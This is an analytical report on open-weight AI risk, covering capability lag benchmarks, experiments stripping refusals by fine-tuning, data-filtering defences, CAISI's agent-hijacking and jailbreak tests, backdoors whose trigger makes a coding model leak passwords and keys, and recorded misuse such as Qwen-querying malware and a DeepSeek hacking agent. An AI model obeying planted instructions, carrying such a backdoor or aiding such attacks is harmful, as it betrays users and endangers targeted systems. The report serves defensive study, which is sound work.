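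Cato's case is stronger on liberty and competition than on security. Cato welcomes evidence that open models now reach more than 90% of closed models' performance. That makes them more useful, but also makes each new release more likely to give attackers something they lacked. Cato also cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case where open models helped, but wrongly attributes the attack to Anthropic's Claude. The agents were OpenAI's.

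Some people reject the choice between defending and restricting open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, similarly want stricter evaluation before release because most controls are unavailable afterward. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), written by an employee of a company that serves open models, argues that the urgent danger comes from closed laboratories whose systems may soon improve themselves, and calls for a halt to frontier development. Open models would have time to catch up during a halt, so the question of whether to publish them would remain.

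Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agrees with critics that users can often remove safeguards easily and that developers can't recall a model, but he wants the United States to publish more. His reasons are that Chinese models will spread regardless and that American researchers are well placed to develop safeguards that are harder to remove. They could share these methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also thinks the two countries would agree on common standards more easily if both had advanced open models to regulate.

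He makes three proposals. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers, to be paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Federal agencies that need to adapt and host models themselves would favour secure, open American models. Closed laboratories would sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' output.

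The plan could reduce accidents, because many businesses would probably choose a safer model if it were equally good and cheap. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker can ignore the safer American model and download the most dangerous one available. For the plan to make a difference to misuse, Chinese developers would have to adopt the new safeguards before publishing their own strongest models.

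## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in tests

How much a new open-weight model adds to attackers' abilities depends partly on how close it comes to the best closed models. In tests during 2026, the leading open-weight models mostly did about as well as closed models released four to eight months earlier. Much of the variation in this lag comes from the choice of tests.

### Measuring a lag

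Evaluators measure an open-weight model's capability lag by finding the first closed model to reach its score on a test and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index of AI ability and calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, but by then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. The lag doesn't measure how much closed models have improved since they first reached the open-weight model's score.

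Epoch AI, a research institute, found that open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and late May 2026. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

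This method favors open models. Epoch AI recalculates the index on many random resamples of the test results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of them. If the open model's main estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the 2026 lag would be six months. The gap in points also suggests that four months understates the lag. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement.

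Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model's measured lag also depends on which closed model it is compared with. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months after GPT-5, and an evaluator could defend either figure as its lag.

### Why some tests show a smaller gap

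The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026. On the tests in DeepSeek's report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as closed models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not choose them to make V4-Pro look worse.

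CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. Every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

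Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was overall about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. Z.ai had claimed that its model's capability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both released in 2026. The table combines results from CAISI's two evaluations.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 99% | 96% | 98% |
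| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software, public) | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles, public) | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| ExploitBench (attacking flaws in Chrome's code, public) | 41% | Not tested | 21% |

The mathematics scores are so close to 100% that a better model could barely score higher. Developers may also have trained their models with the public software test in mind, which could explain why the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4-Pro is 7 points on that test and 34 on the private one. Difficulty probably matters as well, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and still shows a gap of 39 points.

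*How far behind are open models* compared separate sets of public and private tests and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests can overstate the gap, because evaluators often query open models through outside hosts that promise not to keep private questions, and some hosts run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' published scores.

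A model can also score well because it has memorized code used in the test. The security company Irregular tested whether Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could find flaws in open-source code. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such a model might do worse on code that was not in its training data.

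### Cyber tasks

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level.

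AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The one AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was itself below the closed frontier in cyber ability. V4-Pro's lag on this range must therefore be more than seven months, so the headline estimate leaves out the worst result.

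AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it plans poorly over long tasks, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of open models and may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American ones. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The test's most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this in none of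 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

K3 also completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real networks are harder than this test range, which contains a deliberate route for the attack and has no people or software watching for intruders. A real network may have both, and each failed attempt could raise an alarm.

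GLM-5.3 followed in August, and estimates of its lag behind closed models differ. Barry's October estimate, based on Epoch AI's cyber index, was six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). NIST put the lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

| Source | Model | What it measured | Lag |
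|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model each day | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| NIST, reported in October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

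Other tests of GLM-5.3 also gave mixed results. The Straits Times reports that the model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. But it completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

In November, a security company called A Security published a test in which open models outperformed closed ones. It built new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models. Each model worked inside the company's own software, which gave it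 100 leads to follow. The result suggests that open models can equal many closed ones at checking possible flaws, a much narrower job than planning a long attack.

### From months to task length

A lag in months corresponds to a difference in ability that depends on the rate of progress. Suppose the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, doubles every 4.7 months. If open-weight models lag by *L* months, closed models can complete tasks 2^(*L*/4.7) times as long. A four-month lag means tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lag means tasks about 2.8 times as long.

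*Import AI 452* describes a study in which the best models succeeded at half of the tasks that take experts 3.2 hours. On the assumed trend, an open model four months behind would have the same success rate on tasks of about 1.8 hours, and one seven months behind on tasks of about 1.1 hours. The study's estimate of the lag for Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months, which is within AISI's range.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated it at eight months in 2025, which would reduce the factors to about 1.4 and 1.8. The newest closed models have exceeded the faster trend. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After such a jump, a gap of a few months can mean a much larger difference in what attackers can do.

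### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, though some defenders need longer than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

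The lag offers no protection from attacks that open models can already carry out. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out what the fix repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Delivering updates sooner would help protect users.

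Open models that trail the frontier can still help defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. The model was months behind the best closed models at the time.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber risk and began releasing it to selected customers on the 3rd. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one with similar ability to Astra would appear between early January and early April 2027. The eight-month lag that CAISI reported for V4-Pro's general ability would put the date in early May.

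These dates are conditional because the lag may not hold. AISI says that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The same calculation for those two models gave August to November 2026, so GLM-5.3, which launched in August, provides a partial check. A four-month lag would put it level with closed models from April, when the jumps occurred, while a lag of six or seven months would put it level with those from January or February. NIST's and Barry's estimates, though similar, therefore imply different answers to whether GLM-5.3 had made the jump.

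OpenAI also assigned the Critical label using its own judgement, based on more than one benchmark. An open model could match Astra's score on a public test without being able to carry out the same attacks. The starting date is uncertain because Astra existed inside OpenAI before customers could use it.

### What could widen or close the gap

Computing power is one reason for the gap. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model multiplies six by the number of weights used for each token and the number of training tokens. For V4-Pro this is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's estimates are nearly seven times as high for GPT-5 and more than fifty times as high for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both speculative.

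V4-Pro reached GPT-5's level on CAISI's tests eight months later, with perhaps a seventh of the computing. Developers who follow can use methods that others have already tested, and better ones that have appeared since. Catching up sooner would probably take more computing, which is difficult in China because chips are scarce. Some improvements don't require a new base model, though. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage that teaches a model how to carry out tasks. Post-training can also use a lot of computing, so keeping the same base model does not show that the improvement took little.

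Distillation can narrow the gap because a developer can train on a closed model's answers instead of finding its own way to produce them. It works best for tasks that the closed model readily performs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on exploits. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse requests for exploits, leaving fewer answers to copy. This is conjecture, and developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how much distillation has contributed.

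If distillation matters a lot, closed developers could widen the gap by blocking large-scale copying or by restricting their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Restricting a model also makes the measured gap smaller than the real one, because Epoch AI can only score models with enough public test results. Epoch AI notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

Developers of open models can widen the gap by holding back weights. Alibaba offers some of its stronger models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay added only about a tenth to a lag of four to seven months. DeepSeek's December policy on releasing its strongest models could cause longer delays.

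## Experiments on safeguards in models that anyone can modify

How much attackers gain from a capable open-weight model also depends on whether its safeguards still work once they have the weights. In a 2026 test, researchers overcame the refusals of all 21 open-weight models they tested. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, but so far only in small models and against limited attacks.

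### Safeguards inside and around a model

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, but a closed service also has safeguards outside the model. Separate programs check each request and answer, blocking dangerous ones. Staff look for patterns of misuse, and the company can close a customer's account. Customers can't switch these safeguards off because the service runs on the company's computers.

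A download contains the weights but none of the surrounding system, so the developer's filters are "no longer universally enforceable", according to joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that Help Net Security reported in October 2026. The companies advise organizations that run open-weight models to add their own filters, access limits and human oversight, which they can update faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute a model. Attackers who run the models themselves have no reason to follow this advice, though businesses that want to protect their customers have good reason to.

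*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) groups defences against harmful fine-tuning by when they act. Some work while a customer is fine-tuning a model, and others repair the model afterwards. Both kinds need a company that controls the fine-tuning, so an open-weight model can rely only on defences its developer built in before release.

Hossain and colleagues measured how easily further training and other tampering can remove a model's refusals by trying nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a badly damaged model may agree to help with anything but give useless answers. They rated each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, including five versions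 of Llama 3 that other researchers had specially trained to resist tampering.

The test also shows why earlier claims about such defences should be treated with caution. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the model's weights. But according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

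Closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning, as researchers showed with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that restricting open weights does not address this weakness. A closed provider can at least screen customers' fine-tuning data, though attackers have evaded such screening.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this defence by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data, and for the others they removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

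The filter first searched every document for terms taken from a collection of 24,453 documents on such subjects. The stricter version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version used a second program in the final stage of training to judge whether a flagged document was about the unwanted subject. This second program used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

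O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the options together, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general ability.

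The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the team had tried to suppress after training. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the suppression but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge, which matters for companies that adapt a model without meaning any harm.

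Filtering failed when someone supplied the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no defence or combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

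O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help to read it. This is less reassuring for highly capable models, which could combine many papers and explain how to apply them.

They also ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so almost anyone could get the computing power needed. Good training material may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. These requirements could deter an amateur, but probably not a well-funded organization.

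### A challenge to the result, and newer methods

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether filtering caused the resistance. Two sets of weights can give identical answers but learn new material at different speeds. The team used little compute to convert the strictly filtered model into a version that gives the same answers, then trained it on WMDP-Bio questions. After 293 updates it answered 69.3% correctly, compared with 58.5% for the unconverted model and 68.9% for the model trained on all the data. A similar conversion made the unfiltered model learn more slowly. The team concludes that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own.

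The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can't assume a model will relearn slowly just because it knows little at release. It used three runs per setting and less than 3% as many updates as the original attack, and it trained on quiz questions rather than scientific text. On questions left out of the training, the converted model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, a difference within the variation between runs. A longer test on converted models would show how much of the original result still holds.

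Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to improve the filter by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a useful biology article could stay without its unwanted passages. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

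The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and an attacker could teach it medicine with far less work than that figure suggests. Token filtering was about ten times as robust against hostile fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model must understand a subject to recognize it as off limits.

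In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from a model's training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one that made the model worse at predicting those documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed for fine-tuning before the model predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

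| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Removal after training | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times as the models got larger, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker form of suppression on the largest. But an attacker could still undo the effect on the largest model with about 0.01% as many tokens as the roughly 20 billion it learned from, an amount a modern chip could process in minutes. When the attack continued, DETER's lead over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

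These counts can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and a model can get better at that just by learning the vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers. How resistant a model appears therefore depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

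All these experiments used models far smaller than those that worry critics. The largest had 6.9 billion weights, less than half a percent of the number in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking ability may be hard to filter too, because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

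### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assumed that attackers would defeat the model's safeguards and tried to find out what they could then do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system to bring refusals close to zero, then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

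OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the level it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It used its closed model o3 as a comparison because it had already placed o3 below that level. It also compared the altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, where it was one point ahead. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about equal to o3 on average and three to five points ahead of R1-0528. It remained well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Extra training hardly improved its hacking. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks.

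According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in either field. That finding and the similar biology scores of existing open-weight models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably exaggerates what the release added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training. But an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Even so, the test is more informative than counting how often the published version refuses, since attackers don't have to use that version. Tse and colleagues want developers to require worst-case tests before any open release, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 calls for testing without the filters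 used in its online service.

The study also provides some evidence on data filtering in a large model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology. This suggests that a developer who only reduces the amount of dangerous text may gain very little. The result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to remove the subject entirely.

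### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published tests comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). One concern was agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attacker hiding instructions in material, such as an email or website, that an AI agent reads while doing a job for someone else.

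NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them as agents built on leading American models. Since R1-0528's rate can't exceed 100%, the American agents followed at most about 8% of these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

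The government presented these results as proof of American dominance in AI, so the comparison needs a close look. Openness could explain part of the gap if the closed models had filters and DeepSeek's didn't. DeepSeek's training could also explain it if the company put less effort into teaching its models to ignore planted instructions and refuse harmful requests.

An American open-weight model, gpt-oss, can help to separate these explanations. NIST's summary doesn't give its score, but if the 8% is an average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three refused every one. Even 32% is about a third of DeepSeek's rate, so most of the difference would come from something other than open weights. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the 8% can't be used to estimate its score.

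Later Chinese models provide better evidence. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. This resistance must have come from the model itself, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers. A developer can evidently publish weights that resist hijacking and jailbreaks much better than R1-0528 did.

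GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. In ten tests, it never refused to turn software flaws into working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran the American models with their services' filters switched on, so these results don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the filters rather than training.

The developer's training matters most when the user is the target of an attack. A company whose agent reads customers' emails wants it to ignore planted instructions and has no reason to remove that protection. But someone who wants help with a crime can remove the refusals from any downloaded model, whether it comes from DeepSeek, Z.ai or OpenAI. For that person, the gap between 94% and 8% measures only how much trouble they would save by starting with R1-0528.

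### Checking where a copy came from

A user who downloads a model also has to trust whoever prepared the file. Someone can plant a backdoor by altering a few weights, so that the model behaves normally until a secret trigger phrase appears in its input. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the model was used as a programming assistant and the trigger appeared, it disclosed the project's passwords and keys. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. They targeted the memory component that newer models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash use.

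Tests are unlikely to find a backdoor because there are too many possible triggers to try. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 300 billion years. Testers can look for suspicious behaviour in likely situations, but a clean result shows only that none of their inputs activated a backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the same point in their guidance: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

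This is why the guidance puts checking the signature first. To sign a file, a publisher calculates a short code from it, which changes if even one bit of the file does, and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the code and use the publisher's public key to check that it matches the one the publisher signed. If it does, nobody has altered the file since it was signed. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that organizations record an unsigned model as an unresolved risk. Checking first also matters because some model files use Pickle, a format that can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file, before any test of the model begins.

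A valid signature doesn't make the original model trustworthy. F5 Labs, a security research group, notes that outsiders can't check whether anyone interfered with the training. Signatures also don't work for converted copies, so when an intermediary quantizes a Qwen model, Alibaba's signature no longer matches the file. The intermediary can sign the new version, but users then have to trust the intermediary as well as Alibaba, or convert the original themselves.

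## Recorded misuse of open-weight models

Sexual images made with open image generators are the best-documented misuse of open-weight models. State-linked hackers have also used Qwen and DeepSeek models, mostly for routine tasks. The largest hacking campaign that investigators have traced to a particular AI model used Claude, a closed model from Anthropic. This record may be incomplete, because developers can't see what people do with private copies of their open-weight models.

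### Abusive images and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, reported that offenders were already using open image generators to make sexual images of children. Some had made their own versions of the models, according to an article copied in the AI Incident Database. Thorn's case study for Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024) describes offenders fine-tuning models on existing abuse images to produce new images of the same children, sexualizing ordinary photographs, and producing material for extortion.

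Part of the problem began with the training data. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identified hundreds of known abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train models such as Stable Diffusion. Cleaning the dataset helps future models but doesn't change those already in circulation.

Stanford researchers called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024 and described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. Two safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum identify the model as version 1.5 and believe their questions prompted the removal.

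More than a year later, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the model "still circulates widely", but gave no figures. The claim is plausible, because users have kept other image models available after a ban. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on those that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized on the chat service Discord to save the files and uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual images, and Hugging Face removed only some of them.

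The open weights clearly mattered in these cases, because offenders needed them to train a model on images of a particular child, and a company that ran the generator itself could have blocked many of the requests. The number of images and the share that came from version 1.5 are much less certain.

### Malware that queried Qwen

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware in phishing emails sent to government officials. *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of hacking methods, describes it as the first known malware to query a language model during an attack. The program sent task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model, and ran the Windows commands it received, which collected information about the computer and copied documents from certain folders. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, CERT-UA linked the malware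 to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with only "moderate" confidence.

The model probably made little difference to what the attackers could steal. The commands used standard Windows tools, and a programmer could have written them into the malware in advance. Generating them during the attack might have helped the attackers evade security software that looks for fixed commands. But it also made them dependent on Hugging Face, which ran the model on its online service and could have cut off their access.

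### DeepSeek as a hacking agent

The most detailed case from 2026 involves a hacker in Zhuhai, China. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that the hacker had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The hacker sent the agent instructions through Telegram.

In a session in May, the agent first searched for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84, but the attack failed because it required a setting that the vulnerable server did not have. The agent then looked up other recent flaws and chose one in n8n, a similar tool. A search engine for internet-connected systems listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. This attack also failed because it required a public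 upload form, and the forms the agent found required a login.

Meanwhile, the hacker had more success attacking other systems by hand, stealing data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix equipment and running commands on 11 servers that used another product. Unit 42 writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. That estimate seems too high, since a short script can check the software versions on 40 servers. Unit 42 also warns that the automated attacks failed only because of the targets' settings. This is more convincing, because other servers will have weaker settings.

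The hacker reached DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so this case doesn't show that publishing the weights helped. A closed model with equally weak safeguards could have done the same work. The hacker had also set up OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was the hacker's before Unit 42 contacted it.

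This suggests that a closed service can push some attackers towards more permissive models, but Codex may still have helped. The hacker had given it full access to folders used for developing attacks, and Unit 42 notes a correlation between those folders and the successful campaigns. No chat logs survived on the exposed server to show whether Codex contributed.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, has evidence that groups affiliated with the Chinese government also use DeepSeek. According to *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, the firm obtained scripts and logs from several operations. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code. A second used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. A third collected 1,000 internet addresses and mapped a company's domains.

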